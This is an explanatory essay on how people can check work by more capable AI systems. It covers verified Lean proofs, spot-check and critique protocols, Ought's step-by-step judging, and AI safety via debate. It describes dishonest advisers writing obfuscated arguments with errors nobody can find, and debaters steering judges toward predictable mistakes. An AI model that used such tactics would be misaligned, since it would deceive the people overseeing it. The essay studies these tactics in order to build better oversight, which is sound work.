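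When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. A misleading theorem statement is probably a greater danger to a novice than a faulty kernel, because someone can write one without finding a rare bug.

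### A correct theorem with a wrong explanation

AI companies often publish a formal proof alongside an ordinary mathematical paper. The formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the argument in the paper is right. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

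ChatGPT was given a faulty proof and asked to write it in Lean. The proof relied on the claim that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is false because p(0) = 1, while the right side is −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof, but only because it had used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who read the faulty argument and then learned that Lean had accepted the "translation" would correctly believe the theorem but misunderstand why it holds.

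Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. In one place, the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper's proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, separate knowing that a claim is true from knowing why even more sharply, since they reveal only that the claim is true. Suppose a prover claims that a map with 40 borders can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. The prover knows such a colouring but doesn't want to reveal it. They repeat these steps:

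1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around, for example by turning all the red regions blue and all the blue ones red, and then seals each region's colour in an envelope.
2. The verifier picks a border at random.
3. The prover opens the envelopes for the two regions on either side.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the colours match.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one border has matching colours on both sides, so the verifier has at least a 1 in 40 chance of catching the prover each time. The chance that the verifier fails to catch the prover 400 times in a row is at most (39/40)⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 25,000. This holds however clever the prover is, because the prover has to seal the envelopes before the verifier chooses a border.

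If the colouring is valid, the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random in each round. The verifier could have picked such a pair alone, so the exchange gives no help in colouring the map. After 400 rounds, the verifier can be almost certain that a colouring exists but still not know what it looks like.

On a computer, encryption takes the place of the envelopes. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that, given secure encryption, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Deciding whether a theorem has a Lean proof below a given length is an NP problem. In principle, then, Anthropic could have convinced people that Fermat's Last Theorem has such a proof without showing them any of its 13 million lines.

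### Does a decision-maker need to know why?

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority." He wouldn't say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman is right that most people rely on others here. Even Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's Fermat proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. But relying on others for this differs from relying on a doctor, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and a false theorem would almost certainly fail it if the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem. Whether the listener accepts the theorem therefore depends on whether it is true, so the proof informs them even if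 they understand none of it.

Mathematicians usually want understanding as well. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system produces a checked proof and human mathematicians then add an explanation. Someone making a decision may not need the explanation. Suppose a railway manager wants to know whether a new timetable ever puts two trains on the same stretch of single track at once. A checked proof that it doesn't is enough for the manager to approve the timetable.

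Suppose a train leaves six minutes late. The proof holds only if trains run on time, so it no longer applies. A manager who knows that the timetable works because trains pass the junction at least ten minutes apart can see that there is probably still room. The manager could instead have asked for a proof that covers delays of up to ten minutes, but only after thinking of delays in advance. Knowing why a result holds is most useful when circumstances change in a way that the original question didn't cover.

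The timetable is also unusually easy to describe formally, since it consists of places and times. Even so, the proof relies on assumptions about the world that Lean can't check, such as how quickly a train can brake. With many practical questions, nearly all the difficulty lies in the assumptions. A proof that a mole is cancerous, for example, would need premises about how common its features are in harmless moles, and the patient can't judge whether those premises are true.

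Questions about what to do also depend on what people want, which they may not be able to state completely. Even a one-sentence question from the mathematician Paul Erdős needed several extra conditions to express what was intended, as contributors to the DeepMind collection found when they tried to formalise it. A tennis club that asks whether a fund is a "good investment" has far more to specify, including how large a loss it could bear and how soon it might need the money. It may discover some of these conditions only after the fund has lost value.

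## Can a long argument be cut into steps that a novice can check?

Most arguments people act on have no formal version for a computer to check, so a person has to check them. A novice who can't follow a long argument as a whole may still be able to check a *sub-claim*, a step stated so that it can be checked separately. If every step holds and the steps together establish the conclusion, the novice can accept an answer they could not have found. Whether this works depends on how many steps the novice has to check and how reliably they can check each.

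### How many checks are enough?

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and one of them is false. A listener who checks one step at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. If the listener keeps picking steps at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of missing it after n checks is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% only after 59 checks, nearly three times the work of checking every step once. A listener who avoids repeats must still check 19 of the 20 steps to reduce the chance of missing the false one to 5%.

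If a false claim makes half of all possible checks fail, five random checks miss it only about 3% of the time, however long the argument is. Spot checks save work only when one error shows up in many places, as in Freivalds' test of a matrix product. In 1992 computer scientists proved the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which extends this kind of checking to formal proofs in general. An adviser can rewrite a formal proof in a longer form that a reader tests by looking at a few randomly chosen symbols. If the claim is false, whatever the adviser writes will fail at least half of the possible tests. But this method requires a formal statement and a computer, and an error in ordinary prose usually shows up in only one step.

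People also make mistakes when they check. A listener who judges each step correctly 98% of the time will accept a true argument after 20 checks only about 67% of the time. The table compares three ways of checking at this level of reliability. It assumes the worst case, in which any mistake leads the listener to accept a false argument or reject a true one.

| Method | False arguments accepted | True arguments accepted |
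|---|---|---|
| 59 random checks, when one step in 20 is false | 5% | 30% |
| Every one of the 20 steps, once | 2% | 67% |
| Five random checks, when a false claim fails half of all checks | 3% | 90% |

A listener can avoid wrongly rejecting many true arguments by rechecking any step that seems to fail. If the listener's mistakes are independent, a true argument then passes all 20 steps more than 99% of the time, and the false acceptance rate rises only from 2% to about 4%. But someone who misunderstood a step the first time may misunderstand it the same way again.

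### A protocol for a checker who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues, who treat a person questioning an LLM as the verifier in an interactive proof, include these slips in their theory. The person starts by fixing the claim, the number of questions they have the energy to ask, and the highest false acceptance rate they will tolerate, δ. They also start a score at 1. The review then goes as follows:

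1. The LLM gives its answer and an initial argument.
2. The person asks for the details needed for one check and carries it out.
3. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, the person divides the score by a number q̄, defined below.
5. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, and otherwise asks another question. If the questions run out first, they reject it.

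The number q̄ is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check, allowing for human error:

$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.98, q̄ is 0.51, so each pass nearly doubles the score. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. It is about 15 after four passes and 29 after five, so the person needs five.

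The first guarantee is that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the LLM says. When the claim is false, each check either divides the score by q̄, with probability at most q̄, or ends the review with a score of zero, so the score doesn't rise on average. Because the score also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds even if the LLM adapts its answers to the earlier questions.

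The second guarantee concerns true claims and assumes an honest LLM. If the LLM answers each question adequately with probability at least a, and the person needs n checks, they accept a true claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. With a = 0.99, c = 0.98 and five checks, this lower bound is about 86%.

The person can also ask for clarification, but the answers add nothing to the score. The claim therefore gets closer to acceptance only by passing a check that a false claim might have failed, however well the LLM explains it. If the LLM changes its answer, the person has to start again.

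In Zhang and colleagues' conference schedule, Lee is both a keynote speaker and a panellist. The organiser asks whether Lee can attend both sessions, and the LLM points to the two entries. The panel starts 15 minutes before the keynote ends, so the organiser can reject the schedule by comparing those two times.

Accepting a schedule takes much more work. Suppose it has to meet 100 requirements and the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time. If only one requirement is broken, a random check has a 1% chance of picking it. To keep the chance of accepting this flawed schedule to 5%, the organiser needs 332 passes in a row, and even a perfect schedule would almost never pass that many checks. Checking all 100 requirements once would be less work.

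An organiser might prefer to follow up on entries that look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as some questions are still random, but only the random ones count towards the guarantee, because the LLM's answers may have influenced the others. If one question in five is random, the organiser needs 1,663 passes.

The guarantees are only as reliable as the values of q, a and c. For the schedule, q follows from choosing at random from a complete list. The value of c is harder to justify because it has to hold even when an LLM gives accurate answers in a confusing way. An average success rate from an experiment would not show that it does.

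### When do several small checks beat one large one?

Dividing a review into small checks leaves the person less effort to spend on each one and gives a true claim more chances to fail. But each check is easier, and a false claim has to pass all of them. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing the review helps only if each check is easy enough to make up for both drawbacks.

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices with 20 rows and columns. The person should accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. They assume that a person who multiplies the matrices out does so correctly only about 94% of the time, and so might accept about 6% of wrong products. With the same total effort, a person using five rounds of Freivalds' test would accept at most about 3% of wrong products and at least 91% of right ones. Four rounds could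 let through too many wrong products, and six could reject too many right ones.

This example shows that small checks can work better than the full multiplication, but not that they usually do. The human reliability figures are assumptions, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would also meet both targets.

In their simulations, which had no human participants, one LLM questioned another without following the prescribed checks or keeping a score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. These results suggest that questioning an adviser stops helping when the problem is too far beyond the checker's ability,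 but they can't show how reliably people would carry out the protocol.

### What happens when each judge sees only one step?

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested a strict division of labour with human participants. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with sub-claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the steps.

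Each judge worked on a single step and had not read the review. Some judged whether the quotations supported a sub-claim, and others whether the main claim would follow if all the sub-claims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The experiment covered 49 arguments with about four steps each, and on average seven or eight people judged each step.

With the best scoring rule, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. At those rates, acceptance would multiply the odds that a claim is true by about ten. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the data. With another reasonable rule, it accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones, which would multiply the odds by only about 1.5.

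The result depended so much on the rule because judges often disagreed about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, including most of the false claims. The best rule in effect let one very sceptical judge veto a step.

Judges did about as well when they saw quotations offered directly in support of the main claim, with no sub-claims in between, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing the argument helped. The experts had also chosen claims that suited short arguments, and judges might have done worse with longer ones.

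Small doubts about each step also add up over a long argument. If 20 steps are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. Each judge could be right to accept the step they saw even if the conclusion is poorly supported.

### Critiques that point to a flaw

A listener who checks steps at random will mostly check correct ones. If someone points to the false step, one check may be enough. A critique can therefore serve as a short proof that an answer is wrong, even when nobody can give a short proof that it is right.

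In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give the example of a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom. According to a critique, the story is set in a video game. A reader who missed this can confirm it from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve."

In one experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, and some of them saw up to eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had deliberately hidden. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. They spent about as long on each summary either way.

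People with help raised more objections, and the writers of the misleading summaries judged a similar share of them valid (71%, compared with 73% without help). The number of invalid objections therefore rose too. A listener who believes an invalid objection may reject a right answer.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found a similar trade-off in computer code. Their model, CriticGPT, caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

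One of the bugs shows how much easier a flaw can be to confirm than to find. A program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. According to the critique, a folder with a similar name would also pass. Someone who would never have thought of this can see that "/safedir-old" begins with "/safedir" but is a different folder.

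A novice learns much less when a critic finds no flaw than when it finds one. In the experiment with summaries, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws even with the model's help. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

A critique may itself be hard to judge, so some researchers have tried critiques of critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small AI model answered mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. People who reviewed its answers were right 53% of the time, while those who reviewed critiques of the answers did slightly better, at 56%.

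How an adviser presents the steps may matter more. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and locate any mistake. People who read ordinary text succeeded 73.5% of the time. Those who saw the same steps as a diagram, with lines joining each number to the calculations that used it, succeeded 85.6% of the time and were slightly faster.

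Many participants could probably have solved these problems themselves, so the study shows that layout affects how reliably people check steps they understand. Nine out of ten solutions in the collection contained a planted error, so the study is a poor test of how often people wrongly reject a sound argument.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing an AI's suggestions corrected fewer of its mistakes when they also had to supply the right value. Novices often can't supply it at all, so it helps if they only have to judge whether a step is right or wrong.

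### Checking a text claim by claim

Factual statements are among the easiest things to divide, because a statement that makes several claims is true only if each claim is true. For example, a reader who knows no physics can use an encyclopaedia to check separately the three claims in "Einstein was born in Ulm, moved to the United States in 1933 and won a Nobel Prize for relativity." The third is false, because he won the prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

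The AI assistant that Jain and colleagues tested divided each sentence into factual claims and judged each claim separately. Quotations and search results were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. People saw the list of claims only together with the assistant's reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the list alone would have helped.

Having several people check the same sentence helped. On the sentences the assistant was least sure about, individuals who saw quotations were right about 75% of the time, while the majority verdict was right about 85% of the time. A majority vote corrects mistakes that people make independently, but it doesn't help when a quotation misleads most of them.

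Other questions are harder to divide. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts each. People answered the parts on which the model was unsure, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tested this on questions where the model had been least confident.

On questions that required web searches, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than when people worked alone. It was 25 points higher on questions about long texts, unchanged on three sets of questions about deceptive AI, and about 42 points lower on GPQA Diamond. These figures are rough because the test used only 122 questions from eight sources.

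The largest gain is poor evidence that people can check steps, because it came on the long texts, where the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people and did the rest itself. The web questions are a better test, since people received almost half of the parts. But it's unclear how independent their answers were, because the paper is inconsistent about whether they saw the model's answers to the parts.

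### What can't be cut into steps?

Some steps can be judged only in context. One of Ought's false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But that evidence was scattered and no short quotation conveyed it, so a judge who saw only the step had good reason to accept the claim.

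The same difficulty can make people reject true claims. A paragraph in a film review may give strong evidence that the film is good by describing its scenes at length, even though it never says so and no single sentence is strong evidence. Ought suggests that larger arguments with more steps would help, though someone would still have to judge what all the pieces show together.

Dividing a question into parts can also leave the original question unaddressed. The deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study were to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. For a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini divided the task into questions about the gardening advice. People could answer all of them correctly without considering whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

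A short step may still require expertise. For example, a patient can't judge the claim that harmless moles are rarely as lopsided as theirs. The adviser can sometimes replace such a step with one the patient can look up, such as a figure from a medical study. But the patient must then judge whether the study covered similar moles, which may take as much expertise as the original step. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that even experts in a field often find AI-generated solutions hard to verify.

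An adviser who wants to mislead can make this worse by writing an obfuscated argument, one with a faulty step that nobody can find.

Omissions are the hardest problem for step-by-step checking, because a listener can't check a step that isn't there. In another of Ought's false arguments, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both were true, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges didn't notice that no sub-claim linked the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation stated the gap.

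The conference organiser avoids this problem by writing a complete list of requirements before the conversation starts, so the LLM can't leave anything out. For a medical diagnosis or an investment, a novice doesn't know what belongs on the list. The tennis club's treasurer, for example, might never think to ask whether a fund has a penalty for early withdrawal, so someone who knows about funds would have to mention it.

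## Why should two opposing advisers help a judge who is weaker than both?

An adviser selling a fund can hope that a novice won't ask about withdrawal penalties, but a rival who gains by winning the argument has a reason to mention them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose using this rivalry to supervise AI systems more capable than the people judging them. In a *debate*, two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. Each system is trained only to win. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

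### A dispute about a sum

Suppose two advisers, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of a list of 1,024 numbers. Alice says it is 51,300 and Bob says it is 51,360. The judge has no time to add up the list, but can add two numbers and look up a single entry. The debate goes as follows:

1. Each adviser states the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512.
2. The judge checks that each adviser's half-sums add up to that adviser's total. If they don't, the adviser loses.
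3. The judge chooses a half on which the advisers differ. There must be one, because if they agreed on both halves they would agree on the total.
4. The advisers divide that half in two and repeat the process until one number is left.

If both say the first half adds up to 25,000, the judge moves to the second half, where Alice says 26,300 and Bob says 26,360. After ten rounds, Alice says entry 700 is 12 and Bob says it is 72. The judge looks it up and finds 12. This took 20 additions and one look-up, while adding up the whole list would have taken 1,023.

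If Alice gives the true sums throughout, Bob can't win with a false total, however eloquent he is. His half-sums have to add up to that total, so at least one of them is false. The advisers disagree only where Bob is wrong, so each round takes the judge to another of Bob's false sums, and the last round to a false number.

Alice, the second adviser, helps because she can show the judge which half to follow. Without her, the judge would have to guess each time. If Bob had lied about a single entry, the chance of reaching it after ten guesses would be 1 in 1,024.

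The look-up proves Bob is wrong but not that Alice is right, because the judge has seen only one entry. The judge can trust Alice's total only if Bob would have exposed any mistake in it. If both advisers give the same false total, the judge has no disagreement to check.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Counting the primes below 2^60, about a billion billion, would take 60 rounds, and the judge would finish by checking whether one number is prime.

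Debates in ordinary language also follow a single line of disagreement. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali before Alice's objection and Alaska after it, so the debate has to continue until neither adviser expects to change the judge's mind again.

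### What can debate decide in theory?

With one adviser, a judge who can do only quick checks can decide problems in NP, where every "yes" has a certificate. A second adviser helps with claims that have no certificate. If Alice falsely says that no selection from a list of 200 numbers adds up to a given target, Bob can refute her by showing one that does.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. If H is the judge's rule and q is the question, the answer is "yes" when

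$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1$$

Alice can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with a statement x₂, and so on, until the judge decides in her favour.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. It contains NP and also includes problems such as which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues observe that for every problem in PSPACE, some judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer from a debate of polynomial length.

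This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who applies a rule designed for the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the result as an analogy. For human judges, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where this is true.

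In theory, one adviser is sometimes enough. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a single adviser can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, if the verifier can ask random questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this theorem needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem. It doesn't apply if some steps depend on human judgments that the protocol can only ask for, such as whether a study has serious flaws. Competition between two advisers can make up for this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), describes a newer single-adviser method, from *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), that allows human judgments under extra conditions, for example when changing a small fraction of the judgments wouldn't change the final result.

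### When does competition bring out the facts?

Economists have studied a similar question about salespeople and lobbyists. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts consider a decision-maker who depends for information on people with a stake in the decision. They can withhold facts but can't lie, for instance because anyone can verify what they say.

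A sophisticated decision-maker may need only one such adviser. If a fund's seller doesn't mention withdrawal penalties, a sophisticated buyer assumes the worst, so the seller does better to disclose whatever penalty there is. This works only if the buyer knows funds can have such penalties, and the tennis club's treasurer may not know that.

An unsophisticated buyer takes what the sellers say at face value. Competition alone doesn't protect this buyer, since the sellers of two funds with the same penalty could both keep quiet about it. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition leads to the decision the buyer would make with full information. This requires that whenever the buyer is about to choose wrongly, someone who knows the facts prefers the right choice and can prove what supports it. A bank that wants the club's money would be in this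 position if a savings account would suit the club better than either fund.

The result also assumes that the buyer makes good use of the facts after learning them. Competition can therefore reveal the penalty to the treasurer, but not how to weigh it against low fees.

When two debaters defend different answers, their interests are completely opposed, as Milgrom and Roberts's condition requires. But debaters can lie, so the honest one must be able to show the judge where the lie is.

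### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this method. They had people debate physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often produce a long, obfuscated argument for a false conclusion, with plausible steps and an error that neither side could find.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest adviser claims that it is prime, and gives two reasons:

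- It has no prime factor below some number X.
- It has no prime factor above X.

The honest adviser knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Someone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and nobody has published a practical way to factor this number. Alice didn't have this problem in the dispute about the sum, because she could work out every half-sum herself.

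A dishonest adviser can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees one adviser vouch for a complicated argument while the other says it contains an error but can't point to one. Accepting such arguments lets flawed ones through, and rejecting them excludes sound ones.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a real judge. The honest adviser could explain that factors are hard to find, but that an error in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find. The physics debates worried them more because the honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and on the final step they disagreed about most, one adviser thought it was about 100% likely to be true and the other about 96%. If each of 30 independent steps has a 4% chance of being wrong, there is a 71% chance of at least one error,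 so a judge who can't tell 96% from 100% can't tell a sound argument from one that is probably wrong.

These examples show that the difficulty isn't limited to cryptography, but they come from a small number of physics problems, so they don't show how common obfuscated arguments would be elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a false conclusion would need many flaws. Later protocols are designed to enforce one condition or the other.

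### Writing out every step

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob either accepts the argument or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

The honest side needs little more computation than working through the argument takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Someone who claimed that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are too many to list.

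The protocol can also handle questions on which people disagree. For example, suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because its method is flawed. She estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge asks a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of people needed depends on how much small changes in such judgments affect the final result, but not on the length of the review.

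The drawback is that someone has to write the full argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often know things through experience or concepts that a layperson lacks. An expert might recognise the answer in seconds but be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a novice could check step by step.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*), Alice doesn't have to write out everything. She divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find a false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that sub-claim and continues in the same way until it reaches a claim the judge can check directly. Alice gains points if she is right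 about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. The number of points depends on how far off he was.

Suppose Alice offers 20 sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither adviser knows which. Bob says that each is 95% likely to be true but that they can't all be true. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check any sub-claim directly. If Alice picks one and says that Bob's figure is too low, she will gain 0.05 points the 19 times out of 20 that she is right and lose 0.95 points the other time. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob couldn't find the error.

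But Bob could give the same figures if all 20 sub-claims were true. Alice would then gain only 0.05 points by showing that any one of them was true, although Bob was completely wrong about her conclusion. The protocol partly makes up for this by giving later rounds more weight. This is enough only if Alice's argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

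$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion is wrong})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

A smaller ρ means a more robust argument:

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A drug works because 60 of 90 studies say so, and the majority decides | 15 of the 60 | 4 |
| A claim is true because all 20 of its steps are true | 1 of the 20 | 20 |
| A drug works because 50 of 99 studies say so, and the majority decides | 1 of the 50 | 50 |

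Alice may lose with a sound argument if it isn't stable enough. If she is dishonest, she can't win on average, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore protects the judge from false conclusions, but it rejects some true ones when Alice can't find a more stable argument for them.

The original 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects this. But the theorem's bound on Bob's computing work grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim, which may be acceptable for five sub-claims at a time but not for 90.

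Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a sub-claim to dispute. From the 60 favourable studies, he can choose one at random. If most of the 90 studies don't really support the drug, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking one.

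If the claim about each study rests on a similar set of 90 sub-claims, and each of those on another 90, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the end is at least 1 in 64. After 200 such debates, the chance that he has never reached one is at most about 4%. Checking everything would mean judging 729,000 claims.

With this protocol, honesty is each adviser's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guarantees only that Bob has a suitable strategy once Alice's is fixed, and that it works on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it has access only to human judgments, with no information about how people make them. Delicate arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers can make some further assumption about human judgment.

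### How little can the judge read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits (single 0s or 1s) a judge has to read to decide a debate. They call the smallest possible number the *debate query complexity*. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a calculation, and Bob names a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, Alice's result for it and the two values that went into it. For a calculation with s steps, this takes at most

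$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. A calculation with a trillion steps would need about 43. The paper gives a figure of around 20 for a question that is a million bits long, which is about the minimum if the answer depends on every bit.

These numbers are so small because the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. The result therefore shows only that an honest adviser who knows where the error is can point it out to a judge who reads almost nothing. It doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Reading a bit is also much easier than judging whether a study is sound, so 43 bits are not equivalent to 43 human judgments.

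### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct, as Zhang and colleagues note, but real judges make mistakes. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict corrects most random mistakes, but not systematic ones, which the judge makes every time.

Suppose the judge in the dispute about the sum would misread entry 700 as 72 instead of 12. Someone who spot-checked a few entries would probably never reach it. But if Bob knows about the mistake, he can claim a total that is 60 too high and put the whole difference on entry 700. The halving procedure that Alice uses to expose Bob's errors will then lead the judge to that entry, and the judge will misread it and side with Bob every time.

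Voudouris and colleagues made this objection to debate in 2026. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris's team showed systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and suggested that diverse juries might reduce the risk. There is also empirical evidence of this danger, since judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sided with a debater who used a biased argument 62% of the time.

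A jury helps if its members make different mistakes, but it may have to be large. Suppose each juror gets a tenth of the 1,024 entries wrong in Bob's favour, independently of the others. A majority of three jurors would get roughly 29 entries wrong, or about 3%, and Bob needs only one. With 21 jurors, the chance that a majority would get even one entry wrong is about 1 in 700.

These figures hold only if the jurors' mistakes are independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), increasing a jury from one copy of a small AI model to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the copies tended to make the same errors. Using different models didn't by itself make the errors independent. Researchers can measure how much jurors' mistakes overlap on questions with known answers, but the overlap may be greater on the harder questions for which people need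 a debate.

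## Have opposing advisers helped real people judge?

The earliest experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 people recruited online answered questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They chose between two answers and had 90 seconds with the passage, too little time to read it all. On some questions they saw only the passage. On others they also saw quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and on the rest they saw the quotations plus a short argument for each answer.

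The quotations helped people answer correctly, but adding arguments didn't help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the researchers' criteria for being tempting. On those, people were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The other questions showed the same pattern. People were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

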